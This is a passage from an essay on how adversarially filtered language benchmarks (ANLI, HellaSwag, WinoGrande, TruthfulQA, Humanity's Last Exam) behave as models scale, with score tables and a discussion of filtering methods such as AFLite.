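The first large gain came from instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks described in ordinary language. In September 2021, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google published results for FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model tuned this way on dozens of datasets. For the inference tests, they used a version whose tuning data contained no inference or paraphrase tasks. Without any solved examples in its prompt, this version beat GPT-3, which was given examples, by a large margin on ANLI and RTE.

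This suggests that GPT-3 struggled partly because it didn't recognise what the prompt asked for. But the tuning data still included reading-comprehension tasks, some of which ask whether a statement is true according to a passage, and FLAN may have learned something close to inference from them. On tasks left out of the tuning, including inference, instruction tuning improved average scores for models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer.

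In January 2022, Microsoft and Nvidia published *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, which describes a model three times the size of GPT-3. Given several solved examples, the model scored 39.6% on round 2, compared with GPT-3's 34.0%. Its score is about four standard deviations above chance, but the normalised score is only 0.09.

PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did much better. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested it under several conditions in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (July 2022).

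| Model | Prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B | 50 examples, answer only | 36.8 | 34.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 530B | several examples, answer only | – | 39.6 |
| PaLM, 540B | 6 examples, answer only | 69.1 | 55.8 |
| PaLM, 540B | no examples, reasoning first | 49.7 | 45.1 |
| PaLM, 540B | 6 examples, reasoning first | 68.8 | 58.9 |
| PaLM, 540B | 6 examples, majority of 40 reasoned answers | 78.5 | 64.5 |

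Two models of almost the same size differ by 16 points on round 2, so size alone doesn't determine when a model rises above chance. The two also differed in their training text and prompts. Prompting PaLM with three or nine examples instead of six, or rewording the question, changed its answer-only score on round 1 by at most three points.

The jump from GPT-3 to PaLM resembles the selection example. The RTE score rose 12 points, from 72.9% to 84.8%, while the ANLI score rose 32 points in round 1 and 22 in round 2. Finnveden considered PaLM's gains on ANLI unsurprising because the curve had just started to rise, and selection gives a reason to expect a steep rise once it starts.

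Taking the majority vote over 40 reasoned answers raised PaLM's score on ANLI round 1 by nine points but lowered its MNLI score from 82.7% to 79.5%. With a single reasoned answer, the MNLI score was 72.0%. Wang and colleagues guessed that MNLI questions were common in the training text, so the model could answer them well from memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results on new questions suggest instead that models follow cues in the wording, perhaps more readily when they answer immediately.

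Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also published the newest ANLI scores, from November 2026. Every model answered in one word, with no solved examples in the prompt, except Grok 4.7, which reasoned first and was tested on only the first 400 questions of each task.

| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
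| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |

The first three models score within half a point of one another on MNLI but are spread over 24 points on ANLI. ANLI still distinguished between them seven years after Nie and colleagues built it, when older tests no longer did. Grok's 77.9% is nine points above PaLM's average of 68.8% with majority voting, and about seven points below the rough estimate for one human reader. The list doesn't include the strongest models of 2026, and DeepSeek had its reasoning switched off, so these figures don't show the limit of what current systems can do.

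Contamination seems to be a limited concern. The researchers searched the public pre-training text of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo family, for 13-word sequences from the tests. They found passages from 72% of round 1 questions and 71% of round 2 questions, as expected for Wikipedia text. They found only 1% to 4% of the longer claims, which a model would need to have seen to memorise the answers. The training text of most of the other models isn't public.

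OLMo 3 7B scores 14 points higher than the full-size GPT-3, with a twenty-fifth of the parameters and no examples in the prompt. Models can therefore rise above chance on ANLI at a much smaller size than in 2020. We can't tell from these scores whether they also do so at a different loss, because the models use different tokenisers and training text. Evaluating one model on MNLI, RTE and ANLI at several points during its training would show how far apart in loss its accuracy rises on the three tests, and how much of that gap remains after correcting for a preference for one answer.

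## Other tests filtered against models, from HellaSwag to Humanity's Last Exam

Like ANLI, HellaSwag and WinoGrande date from 2019 and were filtered to remove material that a strong model handled easily. Yet Du and colleagues found that scores on both rise steadily as loss falls, while scores on MMLU and GSM8K, which were not filtered this way, stay flat until loss falls to about 2.2. Filtering against a model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a flat stretch.

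The GPT-3 scores in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* show the same contrast. The table gives few-shot accuracy in percent, with the three rounds of ANLI averaged.

| Parameters | HellaSwag (chance 25) | WinoGrande (chance 50) | ANLI (chance 33.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 33.5 | 51.3 | 34.3 |
| 350M | 43.1 | 52.6 | 33.6 |
| 760M | 51.3 | 57.5 | 32.7 |
| 1.3B | 54.9 | 59.1 | 33.3 |
| 2.7B | 62.9 | 62.6 | 32.9 |
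| 6.7B | 67.3 | 67.4 | 33.4 |
| 13B | 71.3 | 70.0 | 33.5 |
| 175B | 79.3 | 77.7 | 37.0 |

On HellaSwag, even the smallest model is well above chance. On WinoGrande, the two smallest models may well be guessing, since a guessing model's score varies by about 1.4 points on the 1,267-question development set. Accuracy on WinoGrande therefore seems to stay flat over a short range of model sizes, but it starts rising at a much smaller size than on ANLI.

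### HellaSwag and its machine-written endings

A HellaSwag question gives the beginning of a video description or a how-to article, followed by four possible endings. One is the real continuation, and the other three were generated by GPT, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-3.

For *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) chose the wrong endings in rounds. In each round, they split the questions at random into two parts and trained BERT-Large on one part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other part, they replaced the generated endings that BERT spotted easily. They repeated this until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. Crowd workers then marked the generated endings that sounded realistic, and the researchers replaced those too. These last replacements raised human accuracy on the video descriptions from 60% to 94%, and BERT's accuracy also rose.

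Such a filter can remove only the flaws that its adversary can detect. For HellaSwag's predecessor, *SWAG* (2018), the adversary was a group of small networks that classified endings by style, and filtering reduced their accuracy from 60% to almost chance. BERT soon reached 86.7% on the finished test, and 74.8% when given only the endings. When Zellers and colleagues tried BERT-Large as the adversary on endings from SWAG's simpler language model, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the endings were too unlike human writing. With GPT's endings, its accuracy fell to chance or below.

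On the final HellaSwag dataset, BERT-Large got 47.3% after training on the task, and people got 95.6% by majority vote. With 20 examples in its prompt and no training on the task, the 760-million-parameter GPT-3 model already did better than BERT-Large.

HellaSwag also tests something unusually close to what loss measures. A model has to pick which of four endings a person would have written, and GPT, an early language model, wrote the three wrong ones. A model that predicts human text better than GPT did should assign low probability to some of GPT's endings, and to more of them as its loss falls. This probably explains much of why the score rises so regularly.

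### WinoGrande and the AFLite algorithm

WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which of two things a word in a sentence refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, paid crowd workers to write 77,000 questions of this kind in pairs. Three other workers checked each question, and about 53,000 passed. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of them, set those aside, and used the model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 or so into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question. An algorithm called AFLite (short for lightweight adversarial filtering) worked on these embeddings:

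1. Choose 10,000 questions at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict the right option from the embedding.
2. Use the classifier to predict the answers to all the other questions.
3. Repeat this with 64 random choices.
4. Give each question a score, the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, counting only scores of at least 0.75.
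6. Start again with the questions that remain, and stop when fewer than 500 reach 0.75 or when no more than 10,000 questions are left.

At the start, about 50 of the 64 classifiers make a prediction for any given question. If 40 of them are right, the question scores 0.8 and is a candidate for removal. The process took an implied 70 or so rounds and left 12,282 questions. Since this is more than 10,000, the algorithm must have stopped because too few predictable questions remained.

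The algorithm looks for patterns across the whole collection that are hard to see in any one question. One discarded pair described a monkey that loved to play with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". A classifier can answer by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loved and the negative word to the thing he ignored, without reasoning about the monkey's behavior. People writing thousands of questions tend to repeat such constructions without noticing.

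RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test after training on 40,938 questions, including those AFLite had discarded. A majority vote of three people scored 94.0%. When the researchers trained RoBERTa only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it stayed at chance, but when they trained it on 10,234 questions drawn from the larger set, it scored 74.7%. Training on the discarded questions evidently helped it answer the hard ones.

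### How the three tests differ

| | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Who wrote the wrong answers | GPT | people, within the question | nobody, since the three answers are fixed |
| Adversary | BERT-Large | linear classifiers on RoBERTa's embeddings | BERT-Large, then RoBERTa |
| What the filter removed | endings that the adversary recognised | questions that the classifiers could predict | claims that the adversary judged correctly |
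| Adversary model's score on the finished test | 47.3% | chance to 79.1%, depending on its training | 0% to about 20% on its own round |
| Human score | 95.6% | 94.0% | about 85% |

The human figures are not quite comparable, because the estimate for ANLI is for a single reader and the others are majority votes.

The number of answer options explains little about when models rise above chance. It sets the chance level and the size of the noise, but models rise above chance later on WinoGrande, which has two options, than on HellaSwag, which has four. Who wrote the wrong answers may matter more, because a better language model gains an advantage over text that a weaker one wrote, but not over text that people wrote.

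HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ANLI used similar models as adversaries, but for different purposes. In HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the filter removed patterns that a model learns by training on thousands of examples from the same dataset. GPT-3 saw at most 50 examples, so it could hardly have learned those patterns, and removing them had little effect on its accuracy. ANLI's writers looked for any way to make a trained model misread a passage. They found claims that depend on numbers, outside facts and the exact meaning of a word, which can also be hard for a language model that has never trained on inference questions.

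### Eighteen adversaries compared

These three tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the adversary. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) varied only the adversary in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They ran AFLite with 18 models, from a very small model to DeBERTa-Large, on four existing tests (the inference tests MNLI and SNLI, and the common-sense tests Cosmos QA and SocialIQA). They trained the linear classifiers only on training questions and applied the same removal rule to separate evaluation questions. Then they fine-tuned all 18 models normally and scored each one on every filtered set.

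Stronger adversaries lowered the scores of almost every model. Most models got between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none got more than 45% on the part that remained after filtering with the best DeBERTa model. On three of the tests, however, the weakest models' scores rose slightly as the adversary got stronger, perhaps because weak adversaries filter out the questions that weak models can answer with simple rules of thumb.

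Filtering also changed the models' rankings. On the inference tests, filtering with a strong adversary left the models scoring between 35% and 45%, close enough that a few questions can decide the order. When the questions had been filtered against a copy of the same model, that model usually dropped several places and never rose, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the two copies separately. A model's score on a filtered test therefore depends on how much it resembles the adversary as well as on its skill.

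Filtering lowered scores less on the common-sense tests Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest adversaries. Phang and colleagues suggest that the models had not yet mastered these tests, so the linear classifiers were worse at picking out the easy questions. By contrast, when a model gets nine in ten questions right, the filter leaves only the hardest tenth.

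Their smaller experiment on ANLI comes closest to the pattern in the GPT-3 results. After fine-tuning on SNLI and MNLI, the same models scored between 60.2% and 90.8% on MNLI. On rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, most of them were at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat it. So models can improve by 25 points or more on ordinary inference questions with no visible gain on ANLI. Unlike GPT-3, these models read the whole text at once and had been trained on inference questions, so the similar curves may have different causes.

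### Disputed questions

AFLite also tends to keep questions that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI evaluation question, so Phang and colleagues could compare agreement before and after filtering. Agreement was high on the questions AFLite removed in its first round, and agreement on the remaining questions fell as the adversary got stronger.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are disputed and every model gets half of those right.

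| | Clear questions left | Disputed questions left | Disputed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary gets 70% of clear questions right | 270 | 50 | 16% |
| Adversary gets 97% of clear questions right | 27 | 50 | 65% |

A later model that gets every clear question right and half of the disputed ones would score 95% on the full set but only about 68% on the set filtered with the stronger adversary. The score on the filtered set can therefore stay low long after the model has learned the task. The disputed questions may be ambiguous, mislabelled or easy to get wrong, and agreement rates alone don't show which.

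ANLI's makers guarded against this by keeping only claims that other people had verified. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, tested whether such checks remove too many ambiguous questions. They trained RoBERTa on ordinary inference questions, on ANLI, or on both, and compared its answers with those of 100 people per question. Accuracy was similar, but the model trained only on ANLI was far too confident on ambiguous questions. This suggests that ANLI contains few such questions, so disputed answers explain low scores on sets filtered with AFLite better than they explain low scores on ANLI.

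### The case for adversarial tests, and Bowman's objection

The usual argument for filtering is that ordinary tests overstate models' abilities. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, found that RoBERTa scored 72.0% on SNLI from the claims alone, without the passages. Filtering the questions with AFLite lowered this score to 48.5%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing, and lowered the score with passages from 92.6% to 62.6%.

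They also showed that filtered questions make better training data. A model trained on the 182,000 SNLI questions that survived a milder filter did better than one trained on all 550,000 on HANS, a test full of claims that reuse a passage's words without following from it. It scored 94%, 46% and 39% on the three kinds of question in HANS, while the model trained on the full set scored 88%, 28% and 22%. Training on a random 182,000 questions gave worse results than either. After further training on ANLI, the model trained on filtered questions also beat the one trained on the full set on all three rounds of that test, by 6.6 points on round 1 and by less than three on the others. WinoGrande was also good training data. RoBERTa trained on it scored 90.1% on the original Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written questions, without training on that set.

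However, human accuracy on the filtered SNLI questions also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may discard questions that are simply easy, as well as those with shortcuts.

Samuel Bowman, one of Phang's co-authors, goes further in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He argues that a test made entirely of one system's failures gives that system zero by design, as long as it makes any mistakes. The same procedure could give a human zero, which would not show whether that person understands language. He accepts using the method to collect training data, analyse errors and compare a known set of models, but wants test makers to choose the skills first and then have careful people write and check questions that cover them.

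His objection applies fully to absolute scores. It is weaker for a series of models that played no part in the filtering, such as GPT-3's eight sizes on ANLI. Their scores can still show improvement, but the point where improvement starts depends partly on which model the questions were filtered against.

### Tests on which larger models first did worse

On some tests, bigger models did worse than smaller ones for a while. TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), has 817 questions that invite popular false answers, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers dropped draft questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, kept 437, and wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was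 17% less truthful than a 125-million-parameter model of the same family.

Selecting questions against the largest GPT-3 model would lower that model's score, but GPT-J was not used in the selection. A simpler reason is that the false answers are common in ordinary text, so a model gives them more often as it gets better at predicting text. Larger models did better when the questions were turned into plain trivia of similar form.

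The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022, asked the public for tasks on which larger models do worse, and its organisers chose eleven. In one, the model must end the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". A model with a lower loss gives "fonder" a higher probability, so better prediction lowers the score. The organisers picked tasks by their downward trend across several families of models, whereas ANLI selected examples by one model's mistakes.

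Wei, Tay and Le (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on PaLM models with 1 to 540 billion parameters. The largest had about four and a half times the training compute of any model in the contest. On most of the tasks, scores fell with size and then rose again at 540 billion parameters, but on five of these the largest model still did little better than guessing.

They suggest, without having tested it, that each task combines the real task with a distractor task. In this explanation, small models can do neither and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task and score below chance, and large models ignore it and do the real task. Changing the prompt to include examples with written-out reasoning also helped, and performance on three of the four tasks they tried then improved with model size instead of dipping.

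A test that mixed misleading questions with ordinary ones could look flat for a while, because falling accuracy on the misleading questions would cancel gains on the others. ANLI could be such a mixture. The average over all its questions can't show whether it is, but the probabilities that each GPT-3 model gave to the right answer on each question could.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024, the leading models scored close to the maximum on many older tests. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 to leave more room for scores to rise. Its final version has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to classics, and most require a short exact answer instead of a choice between options.

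Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, mostly academics, first tested each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question went forward only if the models failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. About 13,000 questions passed this filter out of more than 70,000 attempts, and expert reviewers then selected from those.

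The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low because its questions had been filtered against models. Both o1 and GPT-4o were used in the filtering, but they still scored 8.0% and 2.7% on the full set, largely because a model does not always give the same answer twice. Phan, Gatti and colleagues warn in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that small changes close to zero are poor evidence of progress.

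As with ANLI, the filter also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, estimated in July 2025 that published evidence contradicts about 29% of the answers to the chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers had experts recheck a sample of questions in these fields and health, and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%. If either figure is roughly right, a model with perfect knowledge would score well below 100% in these subjects.

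Scores still rose quickly. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 48.4% for an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, both without tools such as web search. Developers have released several stronger models since then, so the best score in October 2026 is probably higher. Nobody can plot these scores against loss, because developers don't publish comparable losses and much of recent models' skill comes from training after pre-training.

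### Which filters delay improvement

The strength of the model used to filter questions matters most when that model can answer nearly all the questions in the pool. The MNLI results of Phang and colleagues show this, as does Humanity's Last Exam, where scores started near zero because it included only questions that several of the best models had failed. Filtering with a weak model leaves questions that the next generation of models can answer, as happened with SWAG.

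For a filtered test to stay hard, later models must also share the adversary's mistakes. The filters for HellaSwag and WinoGrande mainly removed patterns that a model learns by training on the test's own examples, so they barely affected language models that worked from a short prompt. ANLI's writers looked for examples that a model misread, and different kinds of models misread in similar ways.

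Human checks can shorten the delay before models beat chance. Zellers and colleagues replaced endings that confused human readers, which also made the test easier for BERT, and WinoGrande's checkers rejected ambiguous questions before the filter ran. Without such checks, a test ends up with more disputed and mislabelled questions. These don't keep a model at chance by themselves, but they lower the highest score it can reach and make small improvements harder to see.

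Nobody has measured how far each of these features moves the loss threshold. One could score checkpoints of a single language model on unfiltered MNLI questions and on the sets that Phang and colleagues filtered from MNLI with weak and strong adversaries. If selection alone causes the delay, the model should rise above chance on the unfiltered questions first, and should need a lower loss to do so on sets filtered with stronger adversaries.
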